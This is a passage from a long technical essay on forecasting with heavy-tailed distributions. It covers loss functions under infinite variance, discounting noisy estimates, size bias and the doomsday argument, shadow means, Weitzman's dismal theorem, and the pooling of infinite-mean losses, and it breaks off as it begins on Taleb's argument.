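The squared-error row needs a qualification. In the worked example, every forecast has an infinite expected squared error, so the penalty cannot rank them. Gneiting states formally that squared error makes the mean the unique best forecast only when the second moment is finite. One remedy is to compare forecasts by the expected difference between their penalties, which is finite whenever the mean is, because the square of the unknown count cancels. A forecast of 1,587 then does worse than one of 3,000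 by about two million, the square of the distance between them.

Another remedy is to choose a different penalty whose expected value is also lowest when the forecast is the mean. Gneiting describes a family of such penalties due to Patton, one of which is y/f − ln(y/f) − 1 for a forecast f and a count y. In the example, its expected value is 0.43 for a forecast of 3,000 (the mean), 0.47 for 4,000 and 0.69 for 1,587 (the median). The mean is therefore still a sensible forecast under infinite variance. When α is 1 or less, the forecaster can report the median instead.

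The Huber penalty grows with the square of small errors but only in proportion to large ones. *Point forecasting and forecast evaluation with generalized Huber loss* (2021) shows that the penalties suited to this kind of forecast include, as edge cases, those for quantiles, such as the median, and for expectiles, such as the mean. In the example, the best forecast is about 1,810 if the penalty switches from squared to proportional growth at an error of 1,000, and about 2,430 if it switches at 10,000, so the forecaster has to decide how much rare, very large errors should count.

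Taleb and colleagues also treat any quantity with α of 2.5 or less as unforecastable in practice, because averages of observations settle too slowly. This is a problem for someone estimating a mean from data, but a forecaster who already holds the belief in the worked example knows its mean exactly. They quote the statistician Andrew Gelman's remark that point forecasts are "close to useless" and forecasts of whole distributions "really hard". Giving several quantiles is often a workable compromise, such as an even chance of exceeding 1,587, a one in ten chance of exceeding 4,642, and a one in a hundred chance of exceeding 21,544.

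### Discounting a noisy estimate

A firm lower bound raises the whole belief, but a rough estimate works differently because it may be too high. Suppose the estimate equals the true count multiplied by a random factor whose natural logarithm is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation s. With s = 1, the estimate is within a factor of 2.7 of the true count about two-thirds of the time.

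Write t for the logarithm of the true count and z for the logarithm of the estimate. Under the Pareto prior the density of t is proportional to exp(−αt), and the likelihood is proportional to exp(−(z − t)²/(2s²)). Multiplying them and completing the square gives, apart from terms without t,

−αt − (z − t)²/(2s²) = −(t − (z − αs²))²/(2s²)

So the posterior for t is normal, with standard deviation s and its centre at z − αs², provided that this is well above the logarithm of the minimum. Hence

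posterior median = estimate × exp(−αs²)

With α = 1.5 and s = 1, the factor is 0.22. After an estimate of one million, the forecaster's median is 223,000 and the mean is 368,000. Smaller counts are more probable to begin with, so the estimate is more likely to be too high than too low. A lighter tail strengthens the effect, and at α = 3 the factor is 0.05. Better evidence weakens it. Four independent estimates with s = 1, averaged on the log scale, are equivalent to one with s = ½, which raises the factor to 0.69 at α = 1.5.

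The formula needs a correction near the minimum, because the count cannot be below 1,000. With the correction, an estimate of 10,000 with s = 1 gives a median of about 2,900, well below the estimate. Under the same heavy-tailed belief, knowing for certain that the count exceeds 10,000 raises the median sharply, to 15,874.

The estimate also makes the variance finite. The chance that an estimate falls short of the true value by a huge factor shrinks faster than any power of that factor, so the posterior is approximately lognormal. The variance would stay infinite only if the estimator's errors had a heavy enough tail.

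With a lognormal prior, the discount depends on the size of the estimate. If the prior has median M and log standard deviation σ, the posterior median is the estimate multiplied by (estimate/M)^(−s²/(σ² + s²)). The table gives the posterior median as a percentage of the estimate, with s = 1 and M = 1,587 for every prior.

| Estimate | Pareto, α = 1.5 | Lognormal, σ = 2 | Lognormal, σ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
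| 100,000 | 22% | 44% | 13% |
| 10 million | 22% | 17% | 1.3% |
| 1 billion | 22% | 7% | 0.13% |

A forecaster with the Pareto prior always discounts by the same factor. A forecaster with the wide lognormal prior discounts less than that at 100,000 and more at ten million and above.

The choice of prior therefore matters much more when an estimate is extreme. Dickens's essay *On Priors* compares charities by the good they do, measured in units of GiveDirectly, which gives cash to poor households, and sets the prior median at 1. The estimate for the Against Malaria Foundation is 11, with an error of about a factor of two. A Pareto prior with α = 1.5 reduces this to 8.5, and a lognormal prior with a standard deviation of half an order of magnitude reduces it to 5.8. The estimate for work on existential risk is 10^40, with an error of two orders of magnitude, and the same priors reduce it to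 about 6 × 10^30 and 225, respectively.

These figures are not directly comparable, since the Pareto ones are posterior means and the lognormal ones are posterior medians. The Pareto median in the last case would be about 1.5 × 10^26. Either way, the Pareto prior removes at least nine orders of magnitude and still leaves an enormous number. Dickens preferred the lognormal partly because the Pareto conclusions seemed implausible, but conceded that this was not strong reasoning. Data have not settled the choice between them. *charity cost effectiveness really does follow a power law*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, lists several things still needed, including more data on the outer tail to tell a Pareto from a lognormal.

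When the error has a fixed absolute size, large estimates deserve more trust because the error is small in proportion to them. Azevedo, Deng and colleagues (2019), in *Empirical Bayes Estimation of Treatment Effects with Many A/B Tests*, discuss randomised trials of changes to Microsoft's Bing search engine. A typical trial measured a percentage improvement with a standard error of 0.0224. With a normal prior, the posterior mean is a fixed proportion of every estimate, about 40 per cent when the prior's variance matches the data. Their preferred prior is close to a Student t with 1.31 degrees of freedom, so its variance is infinite. Their cut-offs for adopting a change imply that the expected true gain is only 0.01 per cent when the estimated gain is 0.054 per cent, but 0.05 per cent when the estimated gain is 0.081 per cent. *On Post-Selection Inference in A/B Tests* (2019) also notes that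 when the prior's tail is heavier than normal, the adjustment is smaller for larger effects.

A forecaster with multiplicative errors often does not know s. Suppose the forecaster thinks that s is equally likely to be ½ or 2, and then sees an estimate far above the minimum. Under the Pareto prior, the probability of seeing such an estimate is proportional to exp(α²s²/2). At α = 1.5, this is 68 times as large for s = 2 as for s = ½, so the estimate is strong evidence that the method behind it is unreliable. The posterior median falls to about 0.3 per cent of the estimate, compared with 69 per cent if the forecaster knew that s was ½.

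## The typical group and the group of a typical member

Suppose a school has nine classes of 10 students and one class of 90. The average class has 18 students, but the average student is in a class of 50, because half of the 180 students are in the large one. The first average counts each class once, and the second counts each student once. The second average therefore depends on the variance of class sizes as well as their mean. If a forecaster's belief about the size of a group has a heavy enough tail, the expected size of a typical member's group is infinite.

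### Lunch tables, buses and friends

A survey that asks people about the size of their group can overstate the average size without anyone noticing. *Size bias, sampling, the waiting time paradox, and infinite divisibility* (2010) describes a hypothetical survey that asks 100 students how many people sat at their lunch table. Twenty ate alone, 30 sat at tables of two, 30 at tables of three and 20 at tables of four, which makes 20, 15, 10 and 5 tables respectively. The average table had 2 people, but the average answer is 2.5. Only 20 per cent of students say they ate alone, although 40 per cent of tables had one person. Asking random people how many siblings they have exaggerates family size for the same reason, and it misses couples without children.

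The "inspection paradox" is the same effect in time. Suppose buses arrive at random, on average ten minutes apart, and a passenger turns up at an arbitrary moment. The passenger waits ten minutes on average, because random arrivals have no memory. *Size bias for one and all* (Arratia, Goldstein and Kochman, 2013) sets out this argument alongside a plausible but mistaken one, both taken from the probabilist William Feller. The mistaken argument is that the passenger arrives on average halfway through a gap, so the wait should be five minutes. That argument uses the average gap of ten minutes, but an arbitrary moment is more likely to fall in a long gap than a short one, and the gap the passenger lands in averages 20 minutes.

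Field researchers often run into this problem. *Uniform convergence of the empirical cumulative distribution function under informative selection* (2012) lists several cases: sampling textile fibres favours long ones, interviewers in a shopping mall mostly meet people who stay for hours, and studies of latent disease over-represent people whose symptoms take years to appear.

Scott Feld first described the "friendship paradox", that on average people's friends have more friends than they do. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Power-law Degree Distributions via Friendship Paradox based Sampling* (2019) explains it by picking a friendship at random and then one of the two people in it. Someone with 100 friends is in 100 friendships, so this method picks them 100 times as often as someone with one friend. *Friendship paradox disappears under degree biased network sampling* (2026) shows that the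 gap between people's average number of friends and that of their friends closes if one also picks the people in proportion to their number of friends, because both averages then use the same weights.

### How size-weighting changes the tail

Let p(n) be the proportion of groups that have n members. The number of people in groups of size n is proportional to n × p(n), and dividing by the mean group size E[N] makes these proportions add up to 1. The result is the size-weighted distribution:

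chance that a random member's group has size n = n × p(n)/E[N]

Multiplying each size by this chance and adding up gives the average size of a random member's group:

E[N²]/E[N] = E[N] + variance/E[N]

In the school, class size has mean 18 and variance 576, so the expected class size of a random student is 18 + 576/18 = 50. Arratia and colleagues show that the formula also holds when both sides are infinite. So if group size has a finite mean but infinite variance, the expected size of a random member's group is infinite. If the mean is infinite, the size-weighted distribution does not exist, because defining it requires dividing by a finite mean.

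For a Pareto distribution, the density is proportional to 1/x^(α+1). Multiplying by x leaves 1/x^α, so the size-weighted survival function is

(L/x)^(α − 1)

Size-weighting therefore keeps the Pareto form and the minimum but lowers the tail index by one. The table applies this to the worked example, treated as a belief about the sizes of many groups.

| | Random group | Group of a random member |
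|---|---|---|
| Tail index | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Median size | 1,587 | 4,000 |
| Mean size, no ceiling | 3,000 | infinite |
| Mean size, ceiling of 8 billion | 2,999 | 2.8 million |
| Chance of exceeding one million, no ceiling | 1 in 31,600 | 1 in 32 |

The ceiling on group size barely changes the mean size of a random group. But it strongly affects the mean size of a random member's group, which at α = 1.5 equals the square root of the product of the minimum and the ceiling. The median size of a random member's group stays close to 4,000 as the ceiling changes.

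A random member's group can be much larger than the typical group even when group size has finite variance, but its mean size is infinite only when the variance is infinite. Weighting a lognormal by size multiplies its median and mean by e^(σ²), which is about 55 when σ = 2. If the lognormal has the same median as the Pareto in the worked example, 1,587, the median size of a random member's group is about 87,000, far above the Pareto's 4,000, and the mean is about 640,000.

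### When membership is evidence about one unknown number

A forecaster usually has one unknown count rather than a collection of groups to sample from, but size-weighting still applies if the evidence is more probable the larger the count is. Suppose the worked example is a belief about how many of the world's 8 billion people carry a new infection. The forecaster tests one random person with an error-free test, and the result is positive. If N people are infected, the chance of a positive result was N divided by 8 billion, so Bayes's rule weights the probability of each N by N. The median rises from 1,587 to about 4,000 and the mean from 3,000 to 2.8 million.

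This is a large revision, but the forecaster had put the chance of a positive result at only about 1 in 2.7 million. If a second random person also tests positive, the mean rises to about 2.7 billion, a third of the world's population. Each random person found to be infected lowers α by one, whereas each captured tank's serial number raised it by one.

### Counting one's own existence as evidence

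Everyone who wonders how many people will ever live is one of those people. Philosophers disagree about whether this fact is like the positive test. The question arose from the doomsday argument, which the astrophysicist Brandon Carter devised and the philosopher John Leslie developed. About 70 billion people have been born so far. A given person's chance of being number 70 billion is 1 in 200 billion if 200 billion people will ever live, and a thousand times smaller if 200 trillion will. According to this argument, someone who thought the two totals equally likely should therefore favour the smaller by a thousand to one.

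The self-indication assumption cancels this shift. Under it, people are more likely to exist if there are many observers, so they should multiply the probability of each hypothesis by the number of observers it contains. Kopf, Krtouš and Page (1994), in *Too Soon for Doom Gloom?*, showed that the cancellation is exact. Taking one's existence into account multiplies the probability of a total of N observers by N, and learning one's birth rank divides it by N. The only remaining update is that the total must be at least as large as the rank. Kopf and colleagues compare this to picking a house at random from all the houses on a short road and a long road. The house is probably on the long road, but if it turns out to be the fifth from the north end, the two roads become equally likely, since each has exactly one such house.

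With a heavy-tailed prior, the order in which we learn these facts matters. The table uses a Pareto prior for the total number of humans, with α = 1.5 and a minimum far below 70 billion.

| What the person takes into account | Tail index | Median total | Mean total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own existence, by the self-indication assumption | 0.5 | four times the minimum | infinite |
| Own existence and a birth rank of 70 billion | 1.5 | 111 billion | 210 billion |
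| Birth rank alone, as in the doomsday argument | 2.5 | 92 billion | 117 billion |

In the first row, the person is certain that the total is finite, but their expected total is infinite. Learning their birth rank removes this paradox. Kopf and colleagues examined how much this information matters for power-law beliefs with a very high ceiling. With their exponents converted to tail indices, learning the rank reduces an enormous expected total to a small multiple of the rank only when the prior's tail index is between 1 and 2, where the mean is finite and the variance is infinite.

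*Apocalypse Now?* (2016) objects that versions of the cancellation ignore the fact that a person's rank rules out every smaller total, and that they rely on a prior proportional to 1/N, which has a finite sum only if N is capped. The first objection does not apply to Kopf and colleagues, who keep the lower bound, and the cancellation does not need that particular prior. But the step that weights by N alone does need a prior with a finite mean. If the mean is infinite, the weighted probabilities sum to infinity, and the person has no probability distribution over N until they take their birth rank into account.

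### Whether a possible person is like a chosen one

In *The doomsday argument and the number of possible observers*, Olum (2000) defends the assumption with a thought experiment about a coin toss. God creates ten people if the coin lands heads and a thousand if it lands tails, each in a numbered room. Olum thinks someone who wakes in one of these rooms should give tails a probability of 99 per cent, then lower this to 50 per cent on learning that the room number is ten or less. Leslie and the philosopher Nick Bostrom start at 50 per cent and move to 99 per cent for heads on learning the same thing.

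Everyone agrees about two laboratory versions. If an experimenter draws subjects at random from a large pool, being drawn is evidence for tails, just as a positive test is evidence for a large outbreak. If the experimenter promised in advance to include a certain person, that person learns nothing about the coin from being there. Olum argues that creation resembles the random draw because every person in the rooms can reason the same way, whereas a promise can cover only a few of them. Leslie objects that this treats people as immaterial souls waiting for a body. Olum also points to a jump in the rival view. Anyone who exists is sure of tails if heads would create nobody, but gives heads a probability of one half if it would create even one person.

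The corresponding claim about durations is much less contentious, because long-lived things are more likely to exist at any given moment. Olum uses it against Gott's rule, which leaves out the greater chance of finding a long-lived thing still in existence. A radioactive nucleus found in a laboratory has the same expected remaining life however old it is, and Gott's rule gets this wrong unless one adds that factor. For Broadway shows that opened between 1970 and 1990, Olum found that running times followed a power law with a tail index of about 0.7 beyond a peak at 50 to 100 days, leaving out a few very long runs. A tail index of 1, with the missing factor included, would reproduce Gott's rule exactly, which helps to explain why the rule did well on long-running shows. For a show that has run four days, the rule gives a 97.5 per cent chance of closing within 156 more, but the figure from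 the records was 78 per cent.

### The presumptuous philosopher

People know roughly their birth rank among humans, but nobody knows their rank among all observers in the cosmos, so in cosmology nothing cancels the weighting toward theories with more observers. In *The Doomsday Argument and the Self-Indication Assumption*, Bostrom and Ćirković imagine physicists with two equally plausible theories, one of which implies a trillion times as many observers as the other. A "presumptuous philosopher" tells the physicists not to bother with the experiment that would decide between the theories, since the one with more observers is a trillion times more likely. Bostrom and Ćirković regard this as close to a refutation of the self-indication assumption.

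Olum accepts the philosopher's conclusion if the theories were equally probable beforehand, but suggests that a theory may deserve less prior probability in proportion to the size of the universe it describes. Without this penalty, a crank could claim that every planet has 10^(10^100) hidden copies, and the huge number of observers this implies would outweigh any ordinary confidence that the crank is wrong.

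Bostrom and Ćirković reply that scientists prefer simple theories, not small universes, and that most cosmologists readily accept an enormous cosmos. They also change the example so that both theories describe a universe of the same size, but one has a trillion times as many observers per unit of volume. Discounting theories that describe larger universes then makes no difference, and the philosopher keeps betting on the crowded theory even after an experiment has produced evidence against it.

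Olum's discount also fails if there is no largest possible universe. Suppose each doubling of the number of observers halves the prior probability. The prior then has a tail index of 1 and an infinite mean. Weighting by the number of observers gives every doubling the same probability, and infinitely many equal probabilities cannot add up to 1. The weighted belief exists only if the prior falls somewhat faster than this, and it has a finite mean only if the prior has a finite variance.

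In *Is Many Likelier than Few?*, Ćirković calls the assumption ad hoc and offers a possible observational test. If only observers within our cosmic horizon count, the assumption favours universes without such horizons, but astronomers now think ours has one. A defender can avoid this objection by also counting observers beyond the horizon.

### Whether it proves that there are infinitely many people

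Weighting hypotheses by their number of observers raises a further problem, because a hypothesis with infinitely many observers then outweighs every finite alternative if it has any positive prior probability. In a 1998 email exchange, the economist Robin Hanson accepted that we are therefore most probably in an infinite universe. Bostrom (1998), in *Re: Objection to the Doomsday Argument?*, answered that the conclusion was stronger, since someone could be certain of it from an armchair. Hanson replied that the argument needs a non-zero prior for infinite universes and gives probability one, which is not quite certainty. Bostrom still called this "a heavy conclusion" and found it hard to see how any empirical evidence could change it, though he did not think it as absurd as it might seem.

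The blog *Bentham's Bulldog* accepts the conclusion. It also argues that one's existence favours the largest number of people there could be, and takes this as evidence for God. *Breaking The Fourth Wall* reports an objection from the physicist Aron Wall. If past experience is a good guide to the future for infinitely many people and not for infinitely many others, the assumption gives no usable probability of being in either group. Wall distinguishes a theory that only breaks down in some case from one that also implies the case is real. The post replies that infinity also causes trouble for ethics and for rival views, and that there is probably some way to reason about it.

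That reply explains why the problem might not be fatal, but it gives no method, and one reader of the post doubts that one is coming. The obvious candidate is density, the proportion of cases with some property as one counts further along a list, but it depends on the order of the list and often does not settle. For example, the proportion of whole numbers that begin with the digit 1 keeps swinging between about 11 and 56 per cent.

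Scott Alexander, in *Highlights From The Comments On Tegmark's Mathematical Universe*, argues that anyone who believes in infinitely many observers must give them unequal weights with a finite total, such as ½, ¼, ⅛ and so on. Otherwise the tallest people in their worlds are as numerous as everyone else, and a person should expect an even chance of being one of them. Such weights restore ordinary probabilities. But if every world's weights have a finite total, one's existence no longer automatically favours an infinite world. How strongly it favours one depends on the weights chosen, and counting observers doesn't determine those weights.

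## Ceilings, infinite expectations and decisions

Most counts that forecasters estimate have an obvious ceiling, though infinitely many observers may be a real possibility in cosmology. No war or epidemic, for example, can kill more people than are alive. A belief that gives no probability to values above the ceiling has a finite variance, so for these counts infinite variance only results from leaving out something the forecaster knows. But in some heavy-tailed beliefs, the size of the finite variance depends mostly on the ceiling.

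The table tests this for Pareto beliefs with a minimum of 1,000. The forecaster rules out every count above the ceiling and scales up the remaining probabilities to sum to 1.

| Tail index | Ceiling | Median | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 800 million | 1,587 | 2,997 | 52,000 |
| 1.5 | 8 billion | 1,587 | 2,999 | 92,000 |
| 0.8 | 800 million | 2,378 | 57,000 | 2.8 million |
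| 0.8 | 8 billion | 2,378 | 92,000 | 11.3 million |

When the ceiling H is high, the standard deviation grows roughly as H^(1 − α/2) for α below 2, and the mean grows roughly as H^(1 − α) for α below 1. The ceiling determines the variance but not the mean when α is between 1 and 2, and determines both when α is below 1. It has almost no effect on the median. The mean's dependence on the ceiling changes gradually around α = 1. At α = 1.1, for example, a ceiling of 8 billion lowers the mean from 11,000 to about 8,800.

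Even when the standard deviation is finite, it may be a poor guide to the outcomes the forecaster expects. With α = 1.5 and a ceiling of 8 billion, half of the mean square comes from counts above 2 billion, which the forecaster gives a chance of about 1 in 3 billion.

A ceiling also helps only if the forecaster knows roughly where it is. Suppose the forecaster's belief about the ceiling is a Pareto distribution with tail index β. A count above x requires both a large draw and a ceiling above x, so the tail index of the count is α + β. With α = 1.5 and β = 0.4, the tail index is 1.9, so the variance is still infinite even though the forecaster is certain that a ceiling exists.

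### The shadow mean

When α is below 1, the average of past data is a poor guide to the mean, because the record probably contains nothing close to the ceiling. Taleb and Cirillo (2015), in *On the shadow moments of apparently infinite-mean phenomena*, propose computing a "shadow mean" from a fitted tail and a known ceiling. They begin by transforming each observation y, using the minimum L and the ceiling H:

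z = L − H ln((H − y)/(H − L))

This leaves the minimum where it was and sends the ceiling to infinity, while values far below the ceiling hardly move. With a minimum of 1,000 and a ceiling of 8 billion, one million becomes 1,000,063, four billion becomes about 5.5 billion, and 7.9 billion becomes about 35 billion. The transformed values have no upper limit, so the analyst can fit a power law to them without contradicting the ceiling. Reversing the transformation turns the fitted tail into a distribution for y, which has a finite mean. If the transformed values follow an exact Pareto distribution, that mean is

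L + (H − L) e^h h^α Γ(1 − α, h), where h = L/H

and Γ(1 − α, h) is the area under the curve t^(−α) e^(−t) from h upwards.

Taleb and Cirillo compare the transformation with truncation, which the first table uses, and with a cap, which moves all the probability above the ceiling onto the ceiling. The next table gives the mean under each method for α = 0.8 and a minimum of 1,000.

| Method | Ceiling of 800 million | Ceiling of 8 billion |
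|---|---|---|
| Truncation | 57,000 | 92,000 |
| Logarithmic transformation | 66,000 | 106,000 |
| Cap | 72,000 | 116,000 |

Taleb and Cirillo prefer the transformation because truncation makes the density drop suddenly to zero at the ceiling. They also say that truncation gives a higher expectation than their method. With α held fixed, as here, truncation gives a lower one, though the order could change if the analyst estimates α separately for each method.

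Cirillo and Taleb (2020), in *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases*, applied the method they had used for war deaths to the 72 epidemics that Corral later reanalysed. They set the ceiling at the world's population, then 7.7 billion, and fitted the tail to the roughly one third of epidemics with more than 200,000 deaths. They estimated 1/α at 1.62, so α was about 0.62. For epidemics above the threshold, they report a shadow mean of 20.1 million deaths, compared with a plain average of 13.9 million.

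The reported shadow mean of 20.1 million appears to be too low. The formula gives about 57 million with the paper's estimates for the tail above 200,000. It gives 20.1 million only with a scale adjusted to describe all 72 epidemics, so that figure should be compared with the plain average for all 72, which was 4.9 million. The correction strengthens the paper's argument that plain averages understate the risk, but the estimate is very uncertain. With the scale held fixed, lowering or raising 1/α by one standard error changes the 57 million to about 14 million or 147 million.

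### The St. Petersburg game

A person who chooses by expected value has no usable answer when the expected value is infinite. In the St. Petersburg game, a player tosses a fair coin until it lands tails and receives 2^n dollars if that takes n tosses. The chance of receiving more than 2^n dollars is 1/2^n, so the payoff has a stepped version of a Pareto tail with α = 1. Each possible payoff of 2^n dollars has probability 1/2^n and so adds one dollar to the mean. The mean is therefore infinite, yet Chen and Wang observe that few people would pay more than 20 dollars to play.

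In 1738 Daniel Bernoulli proposed valuing money by its logarithm. A player with no other wealth would then value the game at exactly four dollars. Chen and Wang point out that the problem remains for other lotteries, since one that pays e^(2^n) dollars instead of 2^n has an infinite expected logarithm. A player following Bernoulli's rule would prefer any fraction of that lottery, however small, to any fixed sum.

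Capping the payout works fairly well for the original game. If the bank can pay at most 800 million dollars, the mean payout is about 30 dollars, and if it can pay 8 billion, about 34. At α = 1 the mean grows only with the logarithm of the ceiling, so a rough estimate of the bank's wealth is enough to set a price.

### Weitzman's dismal theorem

Weitzman argued that climate policy faces a more serious version of this problem, in which the unbounded quantity is a loss. Let C be consumption per person in about two centuries, after climate damage, as a multiple of today's. What Weitzman called the "dismal theorem" has these premises:

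1. Extra consumption is worth more to poorer people. In the standard version, one extra unit is worth C^(−η), where η measures aversion to risk and is often put at about 2. The theorem also covers other forms of utility, if aversion to risk stays above some positive level however low consumption falls.
2. The logarithm of C equals a mean plus a scale s multiplied by a random shock.
3. Nobody knows s, and the prior for it is proportional to 1/s^k for some number k.
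4. Only a finite number n of observations help to estimate s.

Under the last three premises, ln C has a power-law tail, as measurements with an unknown spread do. The theorem is about how much consumption people today should give up for one sure unit in the future. Apart from a discount for time, this amount is the mean of C^(−η). As ln C falls, its probability shrinks only as a power of |ln C| while C^(−η) grows exponentially, so the mean is infinite for every finite n.

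Weitzman's formal statement avoids infinity by setting a floor on consumption, which depends on a parameter λ that measures how much society would pay to reduce the chance of its own destruction. With η = 2, the floor is 1/(1 + λ). If λ is 100, roughly the value of an individual life in multiples of yearly consumption, the floor is about 1 per cent of today's consumption, and an extra unit of consumption at the floor is worth about 10,000 times as much as it is today. If λ is 1,000, the extra unit is worth about a million times as much. Weitzman proves that the price of a sure future unit grows without limit as λ grows, whatever n and k are. Nobody has a good estimate of λ for a whole civilization.

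The theorem does not need infinite variance. If n + k is 30, the variance of ln C is finite, but the mean of C^(−η) is still infinite. The infinity then comes from very remote outcomes. With η = 2 and a modest observed spread, the contributions to the mean start to rise again only when consumption falls below about three ten-millionths of today's level. The result therefore depends on what the utility function implies about consumption too low for anyone to survive.

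### Replies to the theorem

William Nordhaus, an economist who pioneered the modelling of climate policy, argued that the Dismal Theorem holds only under limited conditions (Nordhaus (2009), in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem*). The two most important, according to Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, are that consumption has a heavy enough tail near zero and that the value of an extra unit grows without limit as consumption approaches zero. The second condition implausibly implies that society would have to pay 10 trillion dollars to stop an asteroid even if the chance of impact were one in 10^1,000,000. Nordhaus suggests treating near-zero consumption as extremely bad but not infinitely bad.

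A heavy tail also does not make the expectation infinite without enough aversion to risk. If 1/C has a Pareto tail with index α, the mean of C^(−η) is finite exactly when α is greater than η. Nordhaus estimated the tail from ten-year falls in output per person in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007. The estimated exponent was 4.22 for all falls above about 15 per cent, and 2.36, with a standard error of at least 0.75, for falls of more than 70 per cent. Nordhaus concluded that the tail was not heavy enough, arguing that an exponent of 3 would require η to be at least 4.

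That calculation treats the exponent as one less than the tail index, but the figures come from the slope of the survival function, so they are already tail indices. With an exponent of 3, the theorem would require η of only 3. For the worst falls it would require η of about 2.4, which is within one standard error of the usual value of 2. The evidence therefore favours Nordhaus less clearly than the paper suggests. The evidence also comes from single countries, which could trade with the rest of the world and receive aid from it.

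Nordhaus also used ice-core records to argue that a doubling of carbon dioxide cannot warm the planet by more than about 12 °C. Weitzman's original paper had anticipated such limits. Even with a limit on warming, economists do not know how much damage extreme temperatures would do. In *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique* (2009), Weitzman accepted that the amount society would pay is finite, but argued that it still depends on obscure details of how the analyst thins the tail. He added that Nordhaus's own climate models use the utility function Nordhaus was criticising.

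How much these details matter is partly an empirical question, and Conte and Kelly (2021) survey attempts to answer it in *Understanding the Improbable*. Christopher Costello and colleagues found that society would pay 3 to 5 per cent of consumption to avoid all climate damage, and that this figure hardly changed when they raised the upper limit on possible warming from 20 °C to 50 °C. But they assumed that warming of 11 °C would cost only a fifth of output. Stephen Newbold and Adam Daigneault instead set a floor on consumption. They found that society should pay about 10 per cent of consumption each year if the floor is 0.5 per cent of today's level, and 99 per cent if it is one ten-millionth of today's level.

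These results partly support both sides. The answer reaches 99 per cent only with an absurdly low floor, as Nordhaus would expect. But Conte and Kelly point out that eliminating carbon emissions would cost about 7.4 per cent of world output in one of Nordhaus's models. If paying 10 per cent is worthwhile, the practical advice is therefore to eliminate emissions, as it would be if the answer were infinite.

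Even if the first sure unit of future consumption has an infinite price, society need not give up everything for it. Once society has secured some amount, future consumption cannot fall below it, so further units have finite value. Conte and Kelly credit Larry Karp with showing that, if a guaranteed transfer is possible, society would never move more than half of its consumption to the future. But cutting emissions is not a guaranteed transfer, so its value depends on how much it helps in the worst cases.

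### When pooling losses makes things worse

Sharing independent risks normally protects people against large losses, but the opposite can happen when the mean is infinite. Suppose two towns each face an independent loss that follows a Pareto distribution with a minimum of 1 and α = 1. Alone, each town has a chance of 1/x of losing more than x. If they agree to split the total equally, each has a chance of

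1/x + ln(2x − 1)/(2x²)

which is higher at every x above 1. The chance of losing more than 2 rises from 50 to 64 per cent, and the chance of losing more than 10 rises from 10 to about 11.5 per cent.

Chen, Embrechts and Wang (2022), in *An unexpected stochastic dominance*, proved that this happens for any number of independent Pareto losses with the same minimum and the same α of 1 or less, however the parties divide them. When n parties share equally, any of the n losses can push a party's bill above a very large amount x, but that loss must be about n times as large as x. Sharing therefore multiplies the chance of such a bill by about n × n^(−α), or n^(1 − α). For ten parties, this factor is about 1.6 at α = 0.8 and 0.32 at α = 1.5. The variance is infinite in both cases, so infinite variance alone does not make pooling increase the chance of the largest losses.

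The theorem needs an infinite mean because the mean is the area under the survival function, and sharing identical losses leaves each party's mean unchanged. If the mean is finite, sharing cannot raise the chance of exceeding some levels without lowering it for others. Vincent (2025), in *Diversification and Stochastic Dominance*, shows that sharing always raises the chance of exceeding sufficiently small levels, and gives conditions under which it does so at every level. Vincent also proves a related result for averages of St. Petersburg games.

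A ceiling makes the mean finite, so the theorem no longer holds at every level. With two parties, α = 0.8 and a very high ceiling, sharing still raises the chance of exceeding any given loss up to about a tenth of the ceiling, and lowers it above that. This matters for insurers because Chen and Wang cite estimates of α between 0.6 and 0.7 for losses from nuclear accidents and cyber attacks. The advice is reversed for gains, so someone who can invest in many independent inventions with infinite-mean profits does better by spreading the money, which raises the chance of exceeding any given profit.

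### Choosing when expectations are infinite

Chen and colleagues note that their theorem does not give a risk-averse person who maximizes expected utility a reason to keep losses separate, because keeping them separate and combining them both have an expected utility of minus infinity. To choose between the two, such a person needs a different belief, utility function or decision rule.

Truncating a distribution at a ceiling changes the belief, which is clearly right when the ceiling is real and known, as with a bank's wealth or the world's population. The expectation is then finite, but if the tail index α is below 1 it rises with the ceiling, so an analyst who picks a ceiling for convenience is in effect picking the expectation.

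Bounding the utility function leaves the heavy-tailed belief unchanged but limits how good or bad any outcome can be, so every expected utility is finite, however heavy the tail. A low bound has a serious drawback. Suppose someone measures the badness of d deaths as d/(d + 1,000,000), which is always below 1. On this scale 100 million deaths score 0.990 and 8 billion score 0.9999. This person would prefer a 98 per cent chance of 8 billion deaths, and otherwise none, to 100 million deaths for certain. A higher bound avoids that choice but gives the remote tail more influence. For the economics of consumption, Conte and Kelly describe a utility function proposed by Antony Millner that limits the value of an extra unit at zero consumption. Its results are fairly stable when one parameter exceeds 1, but estimates of that parameter are far above 1 in some studies and below zero in others.

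Stochastic dominance uses no expected values. It favours one option over another if the first is at least as likely to do better than any given level. For example, a measure that cut any death toll by a tenth, with no downside, would lower the chance of exceeding any given level, so it is the better option even if the expected toll is infinite both with and without it. However, the rule gives no answer if the measure also kills 200 people. With a minimum toll of 1,000, the measure makes the smallest disasters worse and the larger ones better.

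Chen and Wang suggest an "overtaking criterion" for such cases. The chooser compares the two options percentile by percentile and averages the differences in value. With α = 0.8 and no ceiling, the average saving from the measure is infinite, so the criterion favours the measure. But it is still an expected-value rule, so a tiny probability of an enormous toll can decide the result.

The philosopher Christian Tarsney argues that stochastic dominance can settle many more choices once people allow for their uncertainty about everything else that affects how well things go. On its own, a gamble with an even chance of losing 1 or gaining 2 neither dominates refusing nor is dominated by it. When an independent, unknown background value is added, the gamble raises the chance that the total exceeds x if the background is more likely to lie in the 2 units just below x than in the 1 unit just above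 it. If the background is widely spread and has a heavy tail, its density barely changes over these short distances, so the condition holds at every x and the gamble dominates. With a normal background, the condition fails far below the mean, where the density rises too steeply.

The same calculation does not imply that anyone must bet on tiny probabilities. Suppose a ticket costs 1 and pays an enormous prize with probability p. Let the background be a Student t distribution with one degree of freedom, which has an undefined mean, and with half of its probability within b of the centre. Buying the ticket dominates refusing it only if p is more than about 0.72/b, however large the prize. With b = 1,000, that is about 1 chance in 1,400. Below this probability, neither option dominates, so the chooser needs some other reason to decide.

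## Taleb's argument and the replies of statisticians

A person whose expected loss is infinite, or depends on very remote outcomes, can look for a better decision rule. Taleb's advice is to change what the person stands to lose. He traded options before he became an academic, and his book *The Black Swan* (2007) has sold more than three million copies. He has restated its argument several times since, and it runs roughly as follows:

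1. In some domains, a few rare extremes account for most of the total.
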